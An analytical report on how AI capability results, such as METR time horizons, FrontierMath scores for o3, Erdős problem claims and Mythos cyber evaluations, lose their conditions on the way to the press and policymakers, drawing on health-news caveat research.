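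METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 12 hours refer to human working time. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, so the figure is not how long the model can work alone, though many people would read it that way. It also doesn't mean that the model can do half of what an employee does in 12 hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and the people who set the times were new to them. An employee who already knew the code might need much less time.

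A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can include tasks the model always completes and tasks it always fails, so it does not give the model's chance of success on any particular task. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

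The horizon also depends heavily on the type of work. In a January note correcting common misreadings, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. METR also points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, which fits the 3/n rule.

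The 12-hour estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In March, METR (2026) tried several reasonable changes to the analysis. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few of them. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

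In another test, METR treated Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

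Claims about the trend in time horizons have better support than claims about a single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person usually differs from another, individual horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

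METR has warned on its web page since May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, it published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on the tasks that require judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

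Records from real work suggest a similar difference. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for agents in its own research. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that 80% horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam worked out the benchmark horizons from a general index of model scores. They also compare different kinds of work, so they do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, but they are a good reason not to apply METR's horizons to office work without further evidence.

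### Who writes the code, and how fast research goes

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies published figures on how much of their own work AI was doing. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) took its figure from a securities filing. Anthropic's engineers were also contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Many readers would conclude that Anthropic's research had become many times faster.

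A simple formula shows why this does not follow. Suppose writing code takes up a share $f$ of researchers' time, and AI makes that part $s$ times faster. Then

$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If coding takes 30% of researchers' time and becomes 45 times faster, their work as a whole becomes only about 1.4 times faster, because the other 70% takes as long as before. Even instant coding would raise this only to about 1.43. This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, faster coding may let them run experiments they would otherwise have skipped, and the calculation leaves out the value of those.

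Anthropic's figures vary widely with what it counts. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Google DeepMind drew a different conclusion from a similar fact. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The two companies may have counted code differently, so their figures do not show which of them gains more from AI. But Google DeepMind's statement shows that a lab can have AI write most of its code without finding that its research has sped up.

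An estimate of the speed-up has to come from other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal information. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explains most, but not necessarily all, of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is more relevant than the share of code, but outsiders cannot check it.

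OpenAI has been fairly careful to distinguish research activity from progress. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with those numbers. A November post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) and subtitled "The jagged frontier", separates the inputs, process and outputs of research. It counts lines of code, experiments and an index of model capability as outputs. The index comes closest to measuring progress, since a lab can write a lot of code without building a better model.

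A controlled trial would be more convincing, but trials have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers now run several agents at once on different tasks. When they do, the time between starting and finishing a task no longer measures how long the developer worked on it.

### What a checked proof establishes

Mathematical proofs avoid many of these problems. Software such as Lean can check every step of a proof, so nobody needs to rely on a grader's opinion or worry about sampling error. If the formal statement expresses the theorem correctly, a proof that passes the check establishes that the theorem is true, even if the model was lucky or needed many attempts.

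The help and time a system was given matter for a claim about its ability. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, had solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs were correct, but they don't show that people had first translated the problems into Lean's formal language, or that the system needed up to three days for some of them. Contestants have four and a half hours for three problems.

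AI systems have since proved much harder theorems, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A single such proof refutes the claim that AI cannot produce original mathematics. To predict how a model would do on the next open problem, a reader would also need to know how many problems its developer tried it on, what each attempt cost, and how much mathematicians helped, for example by choosing the problem or suggesting an approach.

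### When a model fails

A single success can show that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that one setup did not work. The cause could be poor elicitation, too few trials, or a faulty test. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model could fail because it had not been given the name of a function.

Some tests make failure likely by design. Wohnig and colleagues point out that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, includes only those that five chosen models had already got wrong. They give the example of two equally good models, A and B, that each solve half of all tasks. If a test contains only tasks that A solves and B fails, A scores 100% and B scores zero. In its January note, METR acknowledges a milder form of the problem, which is that most benchmark makers, METR included, mainly write tasks that current models cannot yet do.

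The computer scientist Samuel Bowman warned against exaggerating the failures of language models in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). One example is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test. The average score of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Researchers went on citing the result as a weakness of language models in general, even though newer models did far better on the same test. Bowman accepts that companies exaggerate what their products can do, but argues that researchers who respond by exaggerating failures lose credibility and leave the public unprepared for harm from systems that turn out to be more capable than expected.

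Low estimates now go out of date even faster. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low.

A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it is to interpret even a new failure. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $N$ discs, this takes at least $2^N-1$ moves, so eight discs need 255 moves and 15 need 32,767. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size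 their accuracy fell to zero. They also used fewer tokens on the hardest puzzles, and giving them the solution method hardly helped. Many commentators took this as proof that language models cannot reason.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude Opus as a co-author and which Lawsen later described as partly a joke. It was clearly right that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution and that the models had received zero for failing to solve them. It also objected that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed more moves than the models had room to write. At about ten tokens per move, 15 discs would take more than 300,000 tokens, several times the limit of 64,000. But ten discs would take only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size, so the limit explains only some of the failures.

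A follow-up study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), found evidence for both sides. When the river-crossing puzzles were limited to solvable ones, the models handled cases with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages. Later that year, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson and colleagues, described a system that solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was already available when the Apple paper appeared. The researchers gave the model the method, had it make one move at a time, and used votes among repeated answers to catch mistakes. The result shows that the right scaffold can make even a weak model reliable over a very long task, but not that the model could have found the method or kept track of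 the whole solution by itself.

The Apple results support the claim that certain reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably write out long Tower of Hanoi solutions in a single reply. A broader claim of inability needs evidence that the tasks are solvable with the information and tools provided, and that several models failed despite several serious attempts to elicit the ability. Analyzing the errors would help show whether the models reasoned incorrectly or ran out of space. Mathematics can sometimes justify a firmer "cannot". For example, a transformer with too few layers cannot solve a certain retrieval task. Such a result still holds when new models appear, but only for models that meet its assumptions.

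## What happens to the conditions of a result on its way to the public?

The commentators who took Apple's puzzle results as proof that language models cannot reason left out the conditions of the test. People also leave out the conditions of favourable results. In two of the four cases below, a company executive did so first, though people often blame reporters.

### A language that PaLM had already read

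On 16 April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast interviews with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and one of its vice presidents, James Manyika. According to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*, the correspondent, Scott Pelley, compared the arrival of chatbots to the discovery of fire. He then described "emergent properties" as unexpected skills that AI systems teach themselves.

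Viewers saw a Google program answer questions in Bengali. Pelley said it had "adapted on its own" to a language it was not trained to know, and Manyika said that after a little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali". CBS did not name the program, but BuzzFeed News identified it as PaLM, which Google had presented the year before.

Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM lists Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. That small share is still about 200 million tokens, because PaLM's training text contained about 780 billion. Even at five tokens per word, that is 40 million words, or several hundred novels.

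Google had made a more careful claim in 2022, when Pichai said at the company's developer conference that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" and that nobody had explicitly taught it to translate. Parallel sentences are pairs in which one sentence translates the other, and ordinary translation software learns from millions of them. Pichai was therefore describing a model trained on Bengali text but not on these pairs, while the television version claimed that the model had learned Bengali from nothing.

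A Google spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed PaLM was not trained on Bengali. Post said that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, and had learned to translate and answer questions without being trained to do either. This is a fair defence of the 2022 claim, but not of what viewers heard. Mitchell's correction is also limited, because the Bengali in the training data explains how PaLM could write the language but not, by itself, how it could translate it.

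Even the careful version of the claim needed checking. Later in 2023, three Google researchers, Briakou, Cherry and Foster, searched PaLM's training text for translations included by accident. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* reports that the text contained more than 30 million translation pairs across at least 44 languages. In small experiments, removing such text made models noticeably worse at translation, though the effect was smaller in larger models. It may still be true that nobody set out to teach PaLM to translate, but a general claim that its training text contained no translations would be false.

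The linguist Emily Bender objected to a different part of the broadcast, asking what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. Manyika gave no test, metric or error rate, so viewers could not tell whether PaLM translated nine sentences in ten correctly or only the ones in the demonstration.

### Two scores for o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model in a livestream in December 2024, four months before releasing it. One of the tests it cited was FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take a professional mathematician hours or days. According to the machine transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, OpenAI's head of research said that all other available models scored below 2%, while o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test time settings", meaning that OpenAI had let o3 use an unusually large amount of computing on each problem. OpenAI's chart showed two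 scores for o3, one below 10% and one above 25%, with no explanation of the difference.

The speaker mentioned the condition only in passing, and it was easy to leave out. In January, Fortune (2025) reported that o3 had scored "a shade over 25%" and that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%, but it did not mention computing. Readers would naturally assume that all the models had worked under similar conditions.

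Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that the model had done worse than OpenAI originally stated, but explained that both the model and the test might have changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible reasons for the gap. The table combines these with what OpenAI later confirmed.

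| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |
| Model | Preview version | Released version |
| Computing | "Aggressive", amount not given | Less than the preview had |
| Scaffold | Possibly a more powerful internal one | Epoch AI's own, with a Python tool |
| Problems | Possibly an earlier set of 180 | 290 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 15-point difference. If OpenAI used the 180 problems, the standard error is about 3.7 points, which gives an interval of roughly 8 to 22 points.

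The change of problems cannot explain the whole gap either, if the later set kept the earlier problems and added new ones. A model that solved 45 of the first 180 problems would score 25%. If it then failed all 110 new ones, it would still have 45 right out of 290, or about 16%. To fall to 10%, it must also have solved fewer of the old problems, which suggests a difference in the model, the computing or the scaffold.

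ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers could not get the preview's level of computing. ARC Prize had tested both versions on its own benchmark of visual puzzles. The preview solved 76% with less computing and 88% with more, while the released model solved 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. But the preview had trained on 75% of the benchmark's dataset, so computing may explain only part of the drop.

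When ARC Prize tested the released model at its high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. That 82% is misleading because the model tended to finish the easier puzzles first. If the missing answers count as wrong, it solved about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard and asked readers not to report it.

The 25% was probably a real score, but not one that customers could reproduce. OpenAI should have said how much computing power it used and what the two scores on its chart meant. Epoch AI's 10% was closer to what customers would get, but it did not show that the 25% was false. Even reporters who try to be careful can get such details wrong: Crouse advises readers to "dig into the version numbers" but credits the best result to "OpenAI o4", when the model was the smaller o4-mini.

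Readers of the first announcement also did not know that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to much of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know OpenAI was involved. This is a good reason to want an outside test before relying on the score, though it does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

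Both scores also depended on a faulty set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of them. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

### "Listed as open" and "unsolved"

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, from small curiosities to major questions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps track of them on a website, which lists a problem as "open" if Bloom does not know of a solution.

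In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought that problem 339 looked too easy to be open, so he asked ChatGPT about it, and it pointed him to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then found existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), they asked the model to locate a solution to each open problem if one existed, and otherwise to report significant partial progress.

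The claim grew stronger as people at OpenAI repeated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke wrote of ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all of them had been open for decades. Weil's post left out "listed as", so a claim about how a website classified the problems became a claim that nobody had solved them. The word "found" helped hide the change, because it can mean either locating an existing proof or working out a new one.

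Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder misquoted this as "a dramatic misinterpretation", which sounds more like an honest misunderstanding. Weil deleted the post, and the researchers involved admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder. The article also said that searching a scattered literature is difficult and that GPT-5 was good at it, which the embarrassment had obscured.

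Some of the rebuttals were inaccurate too. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 for existing solutions and received references to them, and it was Weil who falsely claimed the solutions were original.

It is hard to be sure that a result is new, even for careful people. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof of Erdős problem 333. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own, and included the words "to the best of our knowledge". Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Barreto acknowledged the error and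 asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly. In January, Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody found an earlier solution.

AI has since solved major open problems. In early 2026, Scientific American wrote that AI was "nowhere near" doing so, but about three months later, in May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, L. Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and in November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the maintainers' announcement of their "full confidence" in the proof. Citing the October 2025 episode as evidence that AI cannot do original mathematics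 is now badly out of date.

These newer results also have qualifiers, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) sets out. The Jacobian counterexample works in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, remains open. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, concerned a version with an outside force. A headline that omits these details credits AI with solving a different problem from the one it solved.

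Claims about many problems at once also need the number attempted. Quanta Magazine quotes a Google DeepMind team whose agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a "per-problem cost of a few hundred dollars". This is more informative than "AI solves nine Erdős problems", but the quotation alone doesn't show whether the cost is per problem attempted or per problem solved. If it is per attempt, each solution cost about 39 times as much. OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026 also included the number of problems attempted, about 4,000. Liu adds that about half the manuscripts were unverified at release, and that OpenAI withdrew three and revised fourteen within days.

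### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. The company claimed a leap in finding vulnerabilities (weaknesses in a program) and in writing exploits, which use a known weakness to crash the program or take control of it.

Some press accounts support a claim about a model's ability with a large total. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) recalls Anthropic's warning that Mythos was so powerful that it had found tens of thousands of bugs. But the number of bugs also depends on how much software a model examines and how much its users spend. Without a count from an earlier model on the same budget, readers cannot tell how much of the total is due to a better model.

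In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for each skill. For exploits, it combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). The index required some judgement. For example, Epoch AI had to estimate the highest achievable score on two benchmarks with impossible or badly described tasks. Epoch AI still considered the jump in exploit writing clear.

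The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had.

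This is not conclusive evidence against the model, because a program that many tools have already checked may have few flaws left to find. The startup AISLE said small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had displayed, but recognising a flaw may be much easier than searching a whole program for it, depending on how much code the tester supplies. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that earlier models were too. Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

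Critics who thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 had often missed a condition as well. There were two versions of the model, an early internal one and the stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Some published comparisons used the early version, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models already scored close to the maximum, so any difference was hard to see.

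News reports also gave different impressions of an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, reported that Mythos was strong on isolated tasks but struggled more with complex attack chains. Both can be true, since a model can improve greatly at something and still often fail. Quinn also reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. This left the question open, but readers could easily repeat it as a finding that the model could not.

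Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to Epoch AI's review, but Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made a video explaining the model, responded to the charge of alarmism. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that people had exaggerated the model's abilities at 50%.

### Launch day and the pressures on reporters

The Bengali and Erdős claims were corrected within days because outsiders could check them against a published paper or a public website. Epoch AI's test of o3 came about four months after the announcement, and its review of Mythos Preview came about two months after. In both cases, a company had announced results for a model that most people could not use, so early stories relied largely on the company's account. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained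 about this and wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and what part people had played.

Companies also assemble their scores in a hurry. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's 3 September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra to track the numbers in it.

| Reported score | First copy | Later that day | Next evening |
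|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes things up. A reporter who read the page correctly could have written that Astra's rate was two thirds lower than Sol's if working from the first copy, or almost four fifths lower if working from the second.

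An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and that the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. This is plausible for the mathematics scores. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, and all the percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 41. Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points is a difference of four problems, which could easily occur between runs on so small a test. The hallucination score is harder to judge. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that OpenAI's technical document for the model did not even give the number of test items.

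Not all of the changes favoured OpenAI, since two Anthropic models scored higher on a health benchmark in some later versions of the page than in the first. Vincent Sunn Chen, an engineer at Snorkel AI, said that model versions and test settings often change in the last days before a launch, and proposed that companies say what changed whenever they revise a score.

Reporters had received some of the numbers before the launch in a draft under embargo, a common arrangement that lets them prepare a story but not publish it until a set time. OpenAI's draft gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and the published page gave 99.99%. The choice of scaffold changed the score far more than this revision did. In ARC Prize's own tests, Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful scaffold and 63% with the benchmark's standard one, and the 63% was still the best result of any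 publicly available model. Depending on which score they used, reporters could have written that Astra had nearly solved the benchmark or that it had more than a third still to go.

Competition gives companies a reason to lead with the larger number. High scores can attract customers and engineers, and Fortune reported that OpenAI might sell shares to the public in 2027. A note on the Astra page said that each score was the maximum across reasoning settings. Reporting the maximum can raise a score, just as publishing the best of several runs can. Few readers would find the note, and a headline is too short to include it.

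Short formats also strip conditions from more careful statements. "Listed as open" would have fitted into Weil's post, but a full account of the o3 score needs the model version, the amount of computing, the scaffold and the set of problems. A livestream speaker has a few seconds for each benchmark, and a television producer has to interest viewers who have never heard of a language model.

In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) puts much of the responsibility for exaggerated claims on researchers. She argues that investors expect quick results, which rewards researchers who exaggerate how new their work is and play down its limits. Journalists may lack the technical background to notice. She gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that its developers described as working "without human knowledge", although people who understood the games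 had designed it. The paper argues from examples, so it does not show how often exaggeration starts with researchers.

Reporters who cannot run a test themselves can still check who ran it. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Journalists*, a guide to a public database of results, suggests checking whether anyone besides the developer has reported a score and whether two scores come from comparable tests. It also warns against treating a missing result as a failure. But the database can only show what someone has disclosed, so it would not have explained the two scores in the o3 chart, because OpenAI had not said what they meant.

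### Experiments on caveats, mostly from health news

Researchers have studied the loss of qualifiers much more closely in health news than in news about AI. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the paper.

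Much of the exaggeration was already in the press releases. A third of them made a stronger causal claim than the paper did, for example by saying that a food prevents a disease when the study had found only that people who eat it are healthier. When the release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. For studies in animals, 86% of the news stories applied the results to people when the release had done so, compared with 10% when it had not.

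This does not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, because press officers and journalists may each be inclined to exaggerate the same studies. Adams and colleagues (2019) tested the effect directly in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with nine British press offices. They randomly chose some of 312 press releases and, before release, suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, or both. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

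Press officers were free to ignore the suggestions, and some releases in the comparison group were cautious anyway, which made any effect harder to detect. When the researchers compared the groups as randomly assigned, 15% of news stories contained a caveat about cause and effect if the researchers had suggested one for the press release, compared with 10% if they had not. That difference could be due to chance. When they instead compared releases with and without the caveat, the figures were 20% and 0%. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because the press officers' choices were not random.

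About four in five news stories left out the caveat even when the press release contained it. News headlines followed the release more closely, matching the evidence in 60% of cases when the release's headline did and in 32% when it did not. This suggests that a condition is more likely to reach readers if it is part of the main claim than if it is in a separate sentence. The trial found no sign that cautious releases got less coverage, which is what people who write them usually worry about.

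Readers do not seem to mind caveats either. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott et al., 2019) reports four experiments in which people read science news with and without caveats.

Another worry is that admitting uncertainty makes people trust a result less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. The experiments used statistics on topics such as unemployment and migration. People noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range only slightly reduced their trust in the number and its source. Saying vaguely that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust more. This suggests reporting a benchmark score as "83%, with a 95% interval of 76% to 90%" rather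 than "around 83%".

Many people now get their science news from chatbot summaries, which can also drop the conditions of a result. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for changes such as turning "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective". The worst models made a claim broader than the original in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human writers. Asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse. These models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

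No published experiment appears to have tested any of this on claims about AI. The health results may not carry over, because a health reporter can usually compare a press release with a scientific paper, while an AI company's announcement may be the only account of a result. Most readers also understand that a study in mice may not apply to people, but few know what a scaffold is or why 25% "in aggressive test time settings" differs from 25%. If a few developers agreed, researchers could run a trial like that of Adams and colleagues. They could randomly choose which announcements include the test setup in the main claim, then count how many news stories mention the setup.

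## How have unqualified results misled policymakers?

Politicians learn about AI results from the same broadcasts and posts as everyone else, but they can write a misunderstanding into a funding condition or a law. Two American cases from 2023 show mistakes in opposite directions. In March, a senator wrote that ChatGPT had decided to learn chemistry. In December, six members of the House of Representatives told a government agency that a finding of emergent capabilities had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

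### A chatbot that "taught itself" chemistry

Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" without anyone programming it to, and that it "made its knowledge available to anyone who asked" (reproduced in Gizmodo, 2023). He cited no test, so readers could not tell what "advanced" meant or how often the answers were right. Three weeks later, *60 Minutes* made a similar claim, telling viewers that a Google program had picked up Bengali on its own.

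Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that every sentence was incorrect. Emily Bender, the linguist who later questioned the Bengali claim, told Gizmodo that ChatGPT had no agency. It could answer chemistry questions because of the text in its training data and because OpenAI had built a product that took questions from the public. Several chemists and other scientists called its understanding of chemistry "superficial and often wrong", according to Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can’t ‘Decide’ to Do Anything*.

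Murphy was wrong that ChatGPT decided to teach itself chemistry, and probably wrong to call the chemistry "advanced", but he was right that nobody had programmed it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers specify how a model learns from data and find out afterwards what it can do. Anyone who took "every sentence is incorrect" literally might conclude that OpenAI had written chemistry into the program.

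Vice made its own mistake by attributing ChatGPT's ability to answer chemistry questions to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the text of the conversation. That cannot explain how ChatGPT answers when the user supplies no chemistry, so the knowledge has to come from training.

The chemists' verdict also went out of date. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, that leading models now exceed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, which includes chemistry questions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Murphy's concern about who could get the knowledge has held up better than the account of how the model acquired it.

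Murphy complained that it was easy to "terminology shame" policymakers and insisted that the premise was right, because handing so many human tasks to AI could be disastrous. But the error matters for policy, because a legislator who thinks a model chooses what to learn may look for ways to restrain the model instead of asking the company that chose its training data what the data contained, how it tested the model and who is liable for mistakes. Bender told Gizmodo that the industry needed rules on data collection, automated decisions and accountability.

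### The letter to NIST

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the director of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute that would write technical guidance and fund outside research. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that the members asked for details of the institute's funding and oversight. They also complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from expert criticism, according to a press release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

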